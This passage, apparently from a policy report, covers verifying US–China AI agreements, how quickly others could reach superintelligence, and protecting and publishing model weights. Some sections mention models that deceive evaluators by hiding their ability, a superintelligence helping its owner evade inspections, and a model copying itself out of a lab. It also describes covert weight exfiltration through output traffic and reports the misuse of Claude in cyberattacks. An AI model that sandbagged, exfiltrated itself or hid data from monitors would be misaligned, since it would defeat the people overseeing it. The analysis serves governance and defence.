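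Protecting what is inside takes more effort. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the ideal check as one that proves compliance while keeping both sides' most important secrets secure. Baker and colleagues suggest running such checks on a separate cluster, in a room within a room. The inspecting side supplies and guards the computers in the inner room, while the host controls the outer room and everything that leaves. The host's model goes in, the inspector's tests run on it, and only a "pass" or "fail" comes out. A thousand such answers could leak at most 1,000 of the 1.6 × 10¹³ bits in a two-terabyte file of weights.

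The records might still reveal other things. The dates of the tests would show how often a laboratory finishes a model, and gaps would show when its chips failed. War on the Rocks warns that a rival can store such details and analyse them later with better AI. The two governments should therefore agree on what records each side collects and when it deletes them.

### Rules on use, and secret gains in method

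Rules on how AI is used are harder to check, because a violation may need very few chips. Generating one token (a word or part of a word) takes about two FLOP per weight, so an agent running on a trillion-weight model at 100 tokens a second needs 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, half the output of one chip. The weights must be spread over many chips, but those chips can serve many agents at once. Ten thousand agents would need about 5,000 chips and 7 MW, which is too little power for satellites to detect reliably. Satellites could therefore miss a secret research laboratory running 10,000 agents if its experiments were small, and they would not detect a single agent choosing targets for a missile battery.

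*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), written for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examines several kinds of possible agreement. According to the initiative's summary, detailed rules on AI in mobile devices such as weapons face severe political obstacles. An inspector would have to examine the software of a working weapon, which its owner could then change in an afternoon. For the rule on human approval, the best available evidence is the approval records that each side would hand over after an incident, which can establish a breach but not prevent one.

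Better training methods could also bring a large run below the notice threshold. Suppose a Chinese laboratory secretly finds a way to get the same model from a tenth of the computation. The 5 × 10²⁶ run would shrink to 5 × 10²⁵, which is below the threshold, and would draw 20 MW. A second gain of the same size would reduce that to 2 MW. All this could happen with every chip in its declared place and every declaration true.

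An inspector could look for such a gain in the results. If a declared model is much better than others trained with similar computing power, its developer has probably made one. This works only if the developer submits the model and the model shows its full ability when tested. The Indian Express reports that Chinese safety guidance already lists models that deceive their evaluators as a risk. The two powers would also have to lower their thresholds regularly, and each reduction would bring more small sites under the rule. Baker and colleagues conclude that checks can't prevent violations indefinitely. They think governments should use them to monitor the most advanced systems and prepare defences before the same abilities become cheap.

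### Superintelligence as cheat and as inspector

A superintelligent system could help its owner cheat in every way described so far. It might find flaws in the chips that sign the records, disguise a forbidden job so that its power use matches a permitted one, or invent the more efficient methods itself. It would also replace the engineers who might have revealed the cheating.

The inspecting side could also use its own system to compare every satellite image, shipping record and job advertisement in a country, or to check a chip's design for hidden functions. The system could read a rival's secret code inside the guarded room, report one word and then be erased, whereas a human inspector couldn't promise to forget the code. Baker and colleagues mention training AIs that work as engineers to refuse to take part in violations and to report them, though the laboratory's staff could remove that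 training.

Each government would suspect an AI inspector built by the other. They could build one jointly, small enough for both to examine, but a small system might miss what a superintelligent one had hidden. It isn't clear that an advantage in either hiding or detecting would last.

Physical facts are safer to rely on, because even a superintelligence can't make a chip compute without power. Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown as the last resort when inspectors can't tell what a site is doing, and think it would work because power to all the site's chips can be cut from a single point. If both countries had superintelligence, they might have to count chips, seal rooms and watch power cables, and put little trust in any record produced by a computer. It would be easier to verify a halt this way than a rule that permits some jobs and forbids others on the same machines.

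### Would the violation come to light in time?

A proposed check is adequate only if a violation can be detected, confirmed and answered before the violator gains a decisive advantage. Nobody knows how long gaining that advantage would take with superintelligence, so a cautious negotiator would set the deadline for a response at the time needed to complete the forbidden act.

The radar at Krasnoyarsk is a good example of a violation that was detected in time. In 1983 American satellites photographed a large Soviet radar under construction in Siberia, where the missile-defence treaty of 1972 did not allow it. The Soviet government denied the violation until 1989, but the delay did little harm because the radar never came into service.

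A secret 200 MW data centre would probably pass the same test, since its owner would need many months to build it and another 100 days to train the model. Suppose the owner needs 12 months in all and the other side needs four to confirm the violation and respond. Analysts then have to find the site within the first eight months. If they have a 20 per cent chance of spotting it each month, their chance of finding it in time is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83 per cent. Responding faster could help as much as using better satellites. If the other side needed only one month to respond, analysts would have 11 months to find the site, and their chance would rise to 91 per cent.

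Misusing a declared site takes much less time. A cluster of 145,000 chips could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 20 days and 10²⁴ in less than five hours. Monthly inspections would come too late for either, so both rules would need continuous recording, with someone reading the results every few days for the first rule and every hour for the second. A machine that fires without human approval does its damage at once, and a secret improvement in methods might never be discovered.

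If a rule fails the test, the negotiators can inspect more often, choose a threshold that takes longer to cross, or limit the chips at each site so that any violation takes longer. If none of these works, they should accept the rule only if cheating would gain little or the victim could survive it. They should repeat the test as chips and methods improve, and whenever the host's conduct changes. For example, a host that starts reporting unusually many chips as scrapped may be moving them elsewhere. If the host delays a visit by a week at a site where the forbidden run takes 20 days, the inspectors lose about a third of the time they have to catch it.

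## Working out who else could obtain superintelligence, and how soon

Better training methods would help other actors as well as those cheating on a treaty. If the United States or China built a superintelligence, others would need less computing power each year to build its equal, and some could steal or download a copy instead. Before deciding how much effort to put into keeping superintelligence from others, the two powers would need to estimate who could follow them, by what route and how soon.

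Forecasts have both underestimated and overestimated how fast nuclear weapons would spread. On 1 July 1949 the CIA named mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet test, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb eight weeks after that estimate. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but fewer than ten did.

### The candidates

France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates have AI industries, with engineers, money and legal access to advanced chips. Countries like these would probably be the first to obtain superintelligence after the United States and China, though neither power would call them rogue. Their laboratories might also be easier to steal from than American ones.

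Sanctioned states such as North Korea, Iran and Russia have capable hackers but can't openly buy the best chips. Money is a smaller obstacle than it seems. The FBI blames North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, enough to buy 50,000 chips at $30,000 each. North Korea would still have to smuggle the chips in, and satellites can spot a site drawing the roughly 70 MW needed to run them together.

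Some nonstate groups have a state's help or protection. Russia has long tolerated ransomware gangs that spare Russian victims, and Iran has armed militias in several countries. A group without a patron has to do everything itself. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had scientists and plenty of money, but it failed to make a working biological weapon before it killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

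OpenAI and its rivals are nonstate actors, and they might have superintelligence before any government does. A single employee can also spread a dangerous technology. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer with access to a European uranium-enrichment project, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and his network later supplied Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya bought designs and thousands of parts but never got an enrichment plant working. A buyer of stolen model weights would need much less industrial capacity to use them.

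### Two governments, two lists

"Rogue state" has never been a legal category. In 1994 Anthony Lake, President Clinton's national security adviser, called Cuba, North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya "backlash states". The State Department replaced "rogue states" with "states of concern" in 2000, and the next administration brought the old term back. The closest equivalent in American law is the list of state sponsors of terrorism, which in 2025 included Cuba, Iran and North Korea. China publishes no such list, rejects sanctions that the UN Security Council has not approved, and has had a defence treaty with North Korea since 1961.

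Washington and Beijing also disagree about which groups are terrorists. Beijing blames the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur militant organisation, for attacks in China. Washington took it off one of its terrorism lists in 2020, saying there had been no credible evidence for a decade that it still existed. Beijing would probably also want to deny superintelligence to Taiwan, which it claims as its territory and which Washington arms.

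*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, describes Bessent's promised protocol as covering "terrorists and other rogue actors". Both governments can accept a phrase like that because each can decide for itself whom it covers. They would agree that it covers al-Qaeda and Islamic State, which are on the Security Council's list, but perhaps few others.

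### Routes and what they require

Training a model from scratch is the slowest route and the easiest to detect. It requires good data and experienced engineers as well as chips and electricity. Someone who steals or downloads a model still needs chips, but far fewer. The two-terabyte model from the earlier example would fill the memory of about 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Fifty chips could run about 100 agents, which might be enough for a criminal campaign but would be too few for a good research laboratory.

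Theft requires an insider or a way into the developer's network. Downloading an open-weight model requires neither, and the publisher can't undo it. Users can strip out the safeguards, pass on copies and run them where nobody is watching, as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

Distillation requires many answers from the stronger model, as well as engineers and computing power for the training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an early case in which a model called DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of a larger model's ability while using 3 per cent of the computing power. Distillation may matter less at the frontier. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues that it contributed little, if anything, to Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in the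 summer of 2026.

The cheapest way to use a frontier model is through an ordinary account. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays from February 2026, Kyle Chan puts the price at several hundred dollars. But the developer can monitor customers and ban them, so they may lose access suddenly.

A single government could decide on its own to give superintelligence to a rogue state or terrorist group it supports. As far as anyone knows, no government has given a terrorist group a nuclear weapon, partly because investigators might trace it back to the source. A government could give away a copy of a model's weights without giving up its own, but it could never take the copy back.

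The table gives rough judgements, assuming that developers guard their weights about as well as they do now.

| Route | State with an AI industry | Sanctioned state | Group with a patron | Criminals or terrorists | Company or individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a model | Likely, after a delay | Possible, later | Only through the patron | Very unlikely | Large companies only |
| Buy or rent chips | Easy | Smugglers and front companies | Through the patron | Small numbers, under false names | Easy for most companies |
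| Steal weights | Possible | Possible | Possible with help | Unlikely without an insider | Insiders are best placed |
| Distil a model | Possible | Possible through front companies | Hard | Hard | Possible for AI companies |
| Download weights | Easy | Easy | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| Ordinary account | Easy | False identities | False identities | False identities | Easy |
| Gift from a patron | From an ally | From an ally | The main danger | Unlikely | Unlikely |

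Downloading is the only route that is easy for everyone, so publishing a model's weights could make the other barriers irrelevant.

### How long it takes to catch up by training

Suppose a follower has one-hundredth of the computing that the leader used. If the computing needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor g each year, the follower reaches that capability after t years, where

gᵗ = 100, so t = ln 100 / ln g.

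This is 4.2 years if g is 3 and 2.6 years if g is 6. To compare followers, suppose the first superintelligence took 10²⁸ FLOP, an invented figure, and each follower can train for 100 days.

| Follower's chips | Training budget | Years at g = 2 | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 10 | g = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29,000 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 6.6 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 2,900 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10.0 | 6.3 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
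| 290 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 13.3 | 8.4 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 2.4 |

The last row matters for verification as well as denial, since nobody can see 290 chips from space.

The difficulty is that nobody knows g. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate it by giving each model a capability score C, based on many tests, and assuming that

C = k × ln F + b,

where F is the training computing, k measures how much capability extra computing buys, and b stands for the quality of the methods and data. They get k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family share a recipe and differ in computing. The average is 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a fixed score fell each year by a factor of

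e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

Using one Llama family at a time gives 4, 5 or 20 instead, and the full range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

Other estimates are no more precise. Epoch AI found published ranges for g that together run from 1.1 to 300. A hundredfold fall takes 48 years at 1.1 and less than ten months at 300. The author's best guess is 10, with an 80 per cent chance that the true value lies between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the model that has reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far, which is close to what a follower would try to build. At a g of 60, the hundredfold fall takes just over a year.

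Chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a g of 3 and adds that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. For a follower with a fixed budget, the combined factor is 3.9 and the wait drops from 4.2 years to 3.4.

A few examples are not enough to estimate g reliably. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4, released in July 2025, with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released six and a half months later, with 5.8 × 10²⁴, about 86 times less. Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher. If this pair reflected the trend, g would be about 3,000. More probably, xAI used its computing inefficiently, or the Grok figure, which Epoch AI labels speculative, is wrong.

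The formula also assumes that the follower learns the leader's methods and gains as much from them as the leader does. Epoch AI thinks much of the progress may come from better data, including text written by stronger models, which a follower may be unable to get. Some discoveries also help large developers more than small ones. In one experiment Epoch AI describes, replacing an older design with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The wait could be much longer than the table suggests if the two powers kept their methods secret, or much shorter if superintelligent systems found better methods and someone leaked them.

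For planning, a g between 3 and 10 seems reasonable, which means a follower with one-hundredth of the computing would need about two to four years to catch up. It could catch up sooner by a faster route, such as stealing the weights. If the chance of a theft is 10 per cent each year, the chance of one within 2.6 years is about one in four.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Actors can get a capable model much sooner by downloading one. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer hardware match the frontier within a year or less.

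AISI estimated that open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to seven months on cyberattack skills alone, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that might take an expert 20 hours, it got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. No one was defending the simulated networks, so the test doesn't show that either model could defeat a well-guarded target.

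Two other measurements are close to this. Epoch AI reported a cyber gap of six to seven months in October 2026, and a study by Lyptus Research found a gap of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find*.

The lag may be larger than common tests suggest. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and finds that the public ones may understate the gap by almost half. Amodei said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber skills, and ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the American leaders on key tests, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model was far behind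 the American leaders when the British and American governments' institutes tested it on offensive cyber tasks. It also did not refuse to help with attacks.

These figures measure the time between public releases and are not forecasts for superintelligence. A developer may have used its model internally for months before release. The figures also depend on companies continuing to publish. The leaders' advantage might grow, since superintelligent systems could achieve more in four months of research than humans could in years.

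### What weaker actors have gained so far

The best evidence on biology comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In this trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through tasks that together resemble building a virus from its known genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and the rest also had the leading AI models of mid-2025 without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

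The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks and usually got further before failing. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would be among a terrorist's hardest problems. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, but weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

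Tests on a computer give a more alarming result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with the internet alone, and that nearly 90 per cent of participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. The contrast suggests that current AI is much better at providing knowledge than practical laboratory skill, which Aum Shinrikyo also lacked. A superintelligence that watched a novice through a camera, or ran laboratory robots itself, might remove that obstacle.

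Cyberattacks require no laboratory work, so an AI model can help carry them out as well as give advice. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its model Claude to extort at least 17 organisations, and that North Korean workers had used it to get and keep remote jobs at American companies. Later that year it disclosed a spying campaign in which Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, according to the summary in *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, which complicates any plan for the American and Chinese governments to police such groups together.

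These figures come from Anthropic, whose product the attackers used, and a state-sponsored group is not a weak actor. The extortion case is better evidence that AI lets one person do a team's work. Anthropic could report on all three cases because the users had accounts it could monitor. An attacker who runs a downloaded model has no such account, so the documented cases probably understate the misuse.

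### American and Chinese views on nonstate actors

The February essays come from the Brookings–Tsinghua talks described earlier. All four authors want the two powers to cooperate against misuse by nonstate actors, but they disagree about how far that cooperation should restrict access to the technology.

Chan proposes common safety guidelines for models, an exchange of information about people caught trying to misuse them, and an emergency line. He wants common rules because attackers would otherwise go to whichever country's models were least restricted. Common rules would work for models that people use through an account, but a user who downloads a model can remove its guardrails whatever the two governments have agreed.

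Michael O'Hanlon, also of Brookings, supports these steps but doubts they will be enough. He expects AI and biology to be harder to regulate than nuclear technology, and points out that governments have never agreed on how to verify the ban on biological weapons. His suggestions include screening people who want to use advanced tools for making DNA. But he thinks such measures will probably succeed only if the major powers stop aiming their technology at each other, and he ends by urging China and Taiwan to find a settlement.

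Qi Haotian sees the most danger where capable tools are poorly supervised, such as in a laboratory that can order materials from abroad with little oversight. He would therefore strengthen regulators, especially in developing countries, and opposes "broad limitations on capability diffusion". Zheng Lefeng argues that two governments can't do the job alone and wants to involve the United Nations. He too rejects "comprehensive technology denial regimes", but accepts limits on nonstate actors' access to the most dangerous capabilities and the inputs they require.

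Zheng's position leaves more room for a bargain than Qi's. Washington could propose a short list of capabilities to withhold, such as help with biological weapons, and in return offer to support poorer countries' own oversight. The list would be harder to write for superintelligence, because one system would have every capability on it.

### Whether stronger defenders can absorb the danger

A common reply is that defenders will always have better AI than followers do. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that when training becomes more efficient, more people can afford a given capability, but the biggest developers can also reach a higher one, so they discover each danger first and have time to prepare. AISI similarly treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as a short period in which defenders can use the strongest closed models before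 attackers get equally capable ones.

Defenders can use open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The article also quotes a critic who replies that hospitals can't change tactics in a week, as a ransomware crew can.

To illustrate the critic's point, suppose a country has 6,000 hospitals and a strong model finds a flaw in their software on the day the model is released. Every two months, half of the hospitals that still have the flaw install the repair. If attackers get an equally strong model after four months, 1,500 hospitals are still exposed. If they get it after seven months, about 530 are.

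A repair can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. Defenders with a better model would gain more from delivering repairs faster than from finding more flaws.

The reply is weaker for biology. Defenders can copy a software fix to a million machines, but they have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to people. Some harms also depend on what the attacker can do, however far ahead the defender is. If a stolen superintelligence could design a pathogen that spread before anyone noticed it, a better American system might shorten the epidemic but could not prevent the first deaths.

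Restraint between the two powers would make defense harder by giving followers time to catch up. To avoid giving away their head start, the two powers would need to use that time to repair software, stockpile medical supplies and screen orders for DNA. They could also keep some advantage by having far more chips to run their systems on.

The two governments should redo the estimate at least twice a year, using the cheapest model that has reached each level of capability. They have less time than planned if small developers start to match the leaders with a hundredth of the computing power, or if open-weight models catch up in less time than hospitals take to install a software patch. If a sanctioned state suddenly gets better at hacking without new chips or a new model of its own, it may already have someone else's model weights.

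## Protecting model weights and deciding which may be published

A follower might need years to train its own superintelligence, but could get one much sooner through theft, distillation or publication. The United States and China both have reason to fear theft, but their companies have taken opposite sides on publication.

### Five levels of security

Specialists usually describe how well weights are protected using the five security levels (SL) in *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report based on interviews with about 30 experts. Each level is defined by the attackers it should stop. The report also lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff or sending soldiers.

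| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login; ordinary cloud security |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on guarded servers; outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists, disloyal employees | Few people with access, and only through software that hinders copying |
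| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; encryption of weights even while in use |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connection; no unsupervised visitors |

Strong protection against one route of attack doesn't make up for weakness against another. A laboratory may guard its main servers perfectly and still lose its model through a forgotten copy. The experts mostly agreed about the lower security levels but not the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a state. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible", and expected companies to need help from national security agencies to reach it.

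Outsiders can only estimate how secure laboratories are. Thiergart (2025), a leader of an industry group working on SL5, guessed in the talk *Security* that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few had perhaps started on SL4, and that some were much further behind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, found that some developers had promised to withstand criminal syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others had made no public promises. A determined intelligence agency could steal a superintelligence from a laboratory at SL3.

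The same report identified no publicly confirmed case of weight theft as of December 2025, but there have been leaks. Copies of a Meta model spread online in 2023 after the company gave it to selected researchers, and the French company Mistral confirmed a leak in 2024. The lack of known thefts is weak evidence of safety, since a thief leaves the original in place. Jacob Coxon, who has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said he was "90% sure" that Chinese spies were already inside the two companies, but NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* gives no evidence for the figure.

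*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard designed for defence against an attacker equivalent to 1,000 specialists working for years with up to $1 billion. It would keep the weights in sealed enclaves where only approved code could run, and would require two people to authorise critical operations. The aim is for laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private firms can vet staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can reliably find malicious material in training data.

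Six months could be too long if AI research suddenly sped up, so a laboratory would have to start before it was sure it needed SL5. It would also lose income, because a sealed network can't serve customers. Thiergart and colleagues expect this income to matter less once a model's main value lies in doing research inside the company, which is also when theft would do the most damage.

### Slowing a thief who is already inside

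A limit on outgoing data helps even after an intruder has reached the weights. Over an ordinary fast connection of 10 gigabits a second, the two-terabyte file from the earlier examples, which is 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, would leave in 27 minutes. But the laboratory could make the only exit just wide enough for the answers of 10,000 agents, each producing 100 tokens a second at 16 bits per token:

10,000 × 100 × 16 = 1.6 × 10⁷ bits a second

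Sending the file would then use the exit's full capacity for about 12 days, and staff would notice that the answers had stopped. A thief who hid the weights in 1 per cent of the traffic would need more than three years. Storing each weight in four bits instead of 16 would cut that to under ten months, with some loss of quality. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking the model's answers for hidden data, so that covert theft would take days or years instead of minutes or hours.

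RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. The limits don't stop an employee from walking out with a drive, so the laboratory also has to search people as they leave.

Research methods are harder to guard than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that some can be learned from a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. A thief who learned the leader's methods would still have to train a model, but could do it with less computing power.

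A model might also try to copy itself out of the laboratory. Thiergart and colleagues treat such a model as a separate kind of insider, though their draft has no measures specifically for it. In her talk, Thiergart doubted that any system could contain a superintelligence indefinitely, but good security might gain time to find a better solution.

### Each power is the other's likeliest thief

SL4 and SL5 should protect American laboratories mainly from Chinese attackers, and Chinese laboratories mainly from American ones. RAND cites an FBI director who implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers, and a newspaper report that American agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. Neither government could therefore safely show the other how its laboratories guard their weights.

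Each government nonetheless depends on the other's security. If ten laboratories had superintelligence, and nine had a 1 per cent chance each year of losing it to criminals or a sanctioned state while the tenth had a 20 per cent chance, the chance of at least one loss in a year would be

1 − 0.99⁹ × 0.8 ≈ 27 per cent.

Making the nine perfectly secure would reduce this only to 20 per cent, while bringing the tenth up to their standard would reduce it to about 10 per cent. If the tenth laboratory were Chinese, Washington would gain more from better security in China than from any improvement at home. But better security in China would also shut out American spies, including those who check whether Beijing is keeping an agreement, and make sabotage under MAIM harder.

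### The locks on nuclear weapons

The United States had a similar interest in the safety of Soviet nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s American engineers developed permissive action links, which are locks that keep a weapon from arming until someone enters a code, so a soldier who seized the weapon could not readily use it. In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No 160* (1962), President Kennedy decided to buy these locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those meant for allied forces.

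The United States wanted the Soviet Union to have the same protection, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities. In December 1962 a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech, so the Soviet Union could learn the principle without learning any American code. According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), earlier contact between specialists helped make cooperation with the Soviet Union possible, while a lack of such contact impeded cooperation with China and Pakistan. American officials also feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons more ready for use if it trusted the locks.

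Sharing the principle was fairly safe because the lock depended on a code that the Americans kept secret. Some protections for model weights also still work when a thief understands them. If two people must approve every copy, he still has to deceive or corrupt both of them, and a low-bandwidth cable still limits how fast he can copy the weights. But the list of people with access and any unrepaired flaws should stay secret.

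American specialists have already published the general principles, so Chinese laboratories can read RAND's levels and the SL5 draft. The two governments could also agree on a minimum security level for any laboratory whose models exceeded a given capability. Each would certify its own laboratories and tell the other only that they had met that level. A false certificate would be hard to expose, but a government would gain little from issuing one, because its own most valuable models would remain open to theft.

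The comparison with the locks is weaker on motive. The United States lost nothing when a Soviet warhead was locked, because it had plenty of its own and no plan to fire stolen ones. But American and Chinese intelligence agencies could each find many uses for the other country's weights. The two governments might therefore share security methods up to SL3, which would stop criminals and most terrorists, and each work out SL4 and SL5 alone.

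Sharing methods that make the models themselves safer is riskier, because the methods can have other uses. RAND's 2025 commentary notes that a developer could use a test of a model's hacking ability to train the model to hack better. Training on human ratings can teach a model to respect American values or Communist Party ideology. Chinese researchers would probably discover most such methods anyway, but RAND argues that even a lead of months could matter. It considers talks on risk management and incident reporting safer, and thinks American officials could learn from China's experience with reporting rules.

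### Controlling access to a model

Perfect security for the weights would not stop a developer from selling a dangerous ability to the wrong customer. In a staged release, the developer starts with a few trusted users and widens access as it learns what the model can do. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos a limited release in the spring of 2026, and OpenAI later released GPT-6 Astra in stages, with customer checks. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that the arrival of Mythos led the Trump administration to consider requiring government review of new models before their release.

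For a model that is good at finding software flaws, the stages might run as follows:

1. The developer's staff and government testers look for dangerous abilities.
2. Companies that maintain widely used software use the model to find and repair flaws.
3. Hospitals, banks and power companies get access after proving who they are.
4. The public gets a version that refuses to plan attacks, and the developer watches for misuse.

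American and Chinese officials would disagree about who should get early access. MacCarthy and Schonander relay a warning that a cyberattack shutting down much of China's manufacturing could have global effects similar to the COVID pandemic's, so the United States has a reason to want Chinese factories protected early. But a Chinese company with early access could pass the model's answers to an intelligence agency or use them to train a rival. Sending fixes to the makers of the factories' software, while keeping the model in the United States, would be safer.

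Restricting access can also harm customers who obey the rules. After the suspension of foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, anyone planning a service abroad had to consider that they might lose an American model through a decision they had no say in. A weaker, downloadable model would look more dependable, even if it had fewer safeguards. Suspensions can therefore push legitimate users towards the open-weight models that are hardest to control.

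### Accusations of distillation

Distillation is a normal method for making cheaper models. Google, for example, distils its large Gemini models into the smaller Flash series (Toner 2026, Senate testimony). Academic researchers also distil companies' models for their work. The dispute is about developers who secretly distil a model against its owner's terms, by opening many accounts under false names and sending carefully chosen questions.

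American accusations grew during 2026. In February OpenAI told a House committee that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, used "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" for this purpose, according to written testimony by Mahmood. The White House memo of 23 April described proxy accounts and attempts to get round the models' restrictions, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the FBI and two other American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reported. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of this, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

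China's embassy called the April accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. Beijing has also threatened countermeasures if Washington uses the issue to contain Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Moonshot has denied that distillation produced the gains in Kimi K3 and credits a change in the model's design, VOA reported. That denial and OpenAI's claim to have stopped people associated with Moonshot from extracting its models' hidden reasoning could both be true, since an attempt can fail or contribute little. The accusers also have a stake in the dispute, because the companies compete with the firms they accuse and the American government wants to preserve its lead.

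Five billion tokens, a figure chosen to illustrate the agencies' "billions", would be 0.025 per cent of the 20 trillion in the earlier training example, far too little to replace the first stage of training. Distilled data could still be valuable in the later stages, and Kyle Chan told VOA that efforts to stop distillation would probably affect those stages first.

Five billion tokens spread over 620 days and 1,000 accounts is about 8,000 tokens per account per day. A busy office worker could use that many, so a developer can't find distillers by volume alone. It has to look for accounts with related questions, shared payment details or hidden locations. According to Tom's Hardware, foreign developers have also bought records of other people's conversations held through legitimate accounts, which no check on customers would catch.

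Just Security presents the stronger argument for government action, which is that distilled abilities could end up in Chinese military and intelligence systems. They could also spread to everyone else if the developer that distilled them then published its model. A rule on publication would cover such a model whether or not anyone could prove where its abilities came from, so the two governments could agree on a rule without first settling the argument about distillation.

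### The case for publishing weights

Most leading Chinese developers publish their best models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep theirs closed. Supporters of publication want outside researchers to examine models directly and repeat each other's experiments, which a paid service doesn't allow. A university in a poor country can adapt a downloaded model to a local language and keep patients' records on its own machines. Publication also prevents two governments and a few companies from deciding who may use the most powerful AI.

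The argument for publishing weights to prevent a monopoly becomes stronger as models improve, because a monopoly on superintelligence could give its owners power over everyone else. But more capable models are also more dangerous to publish. Supervised access for researchers and cheap accounts for poorer countries would preserve many of the practical benefits of publication, but the owners could still withdraw them.

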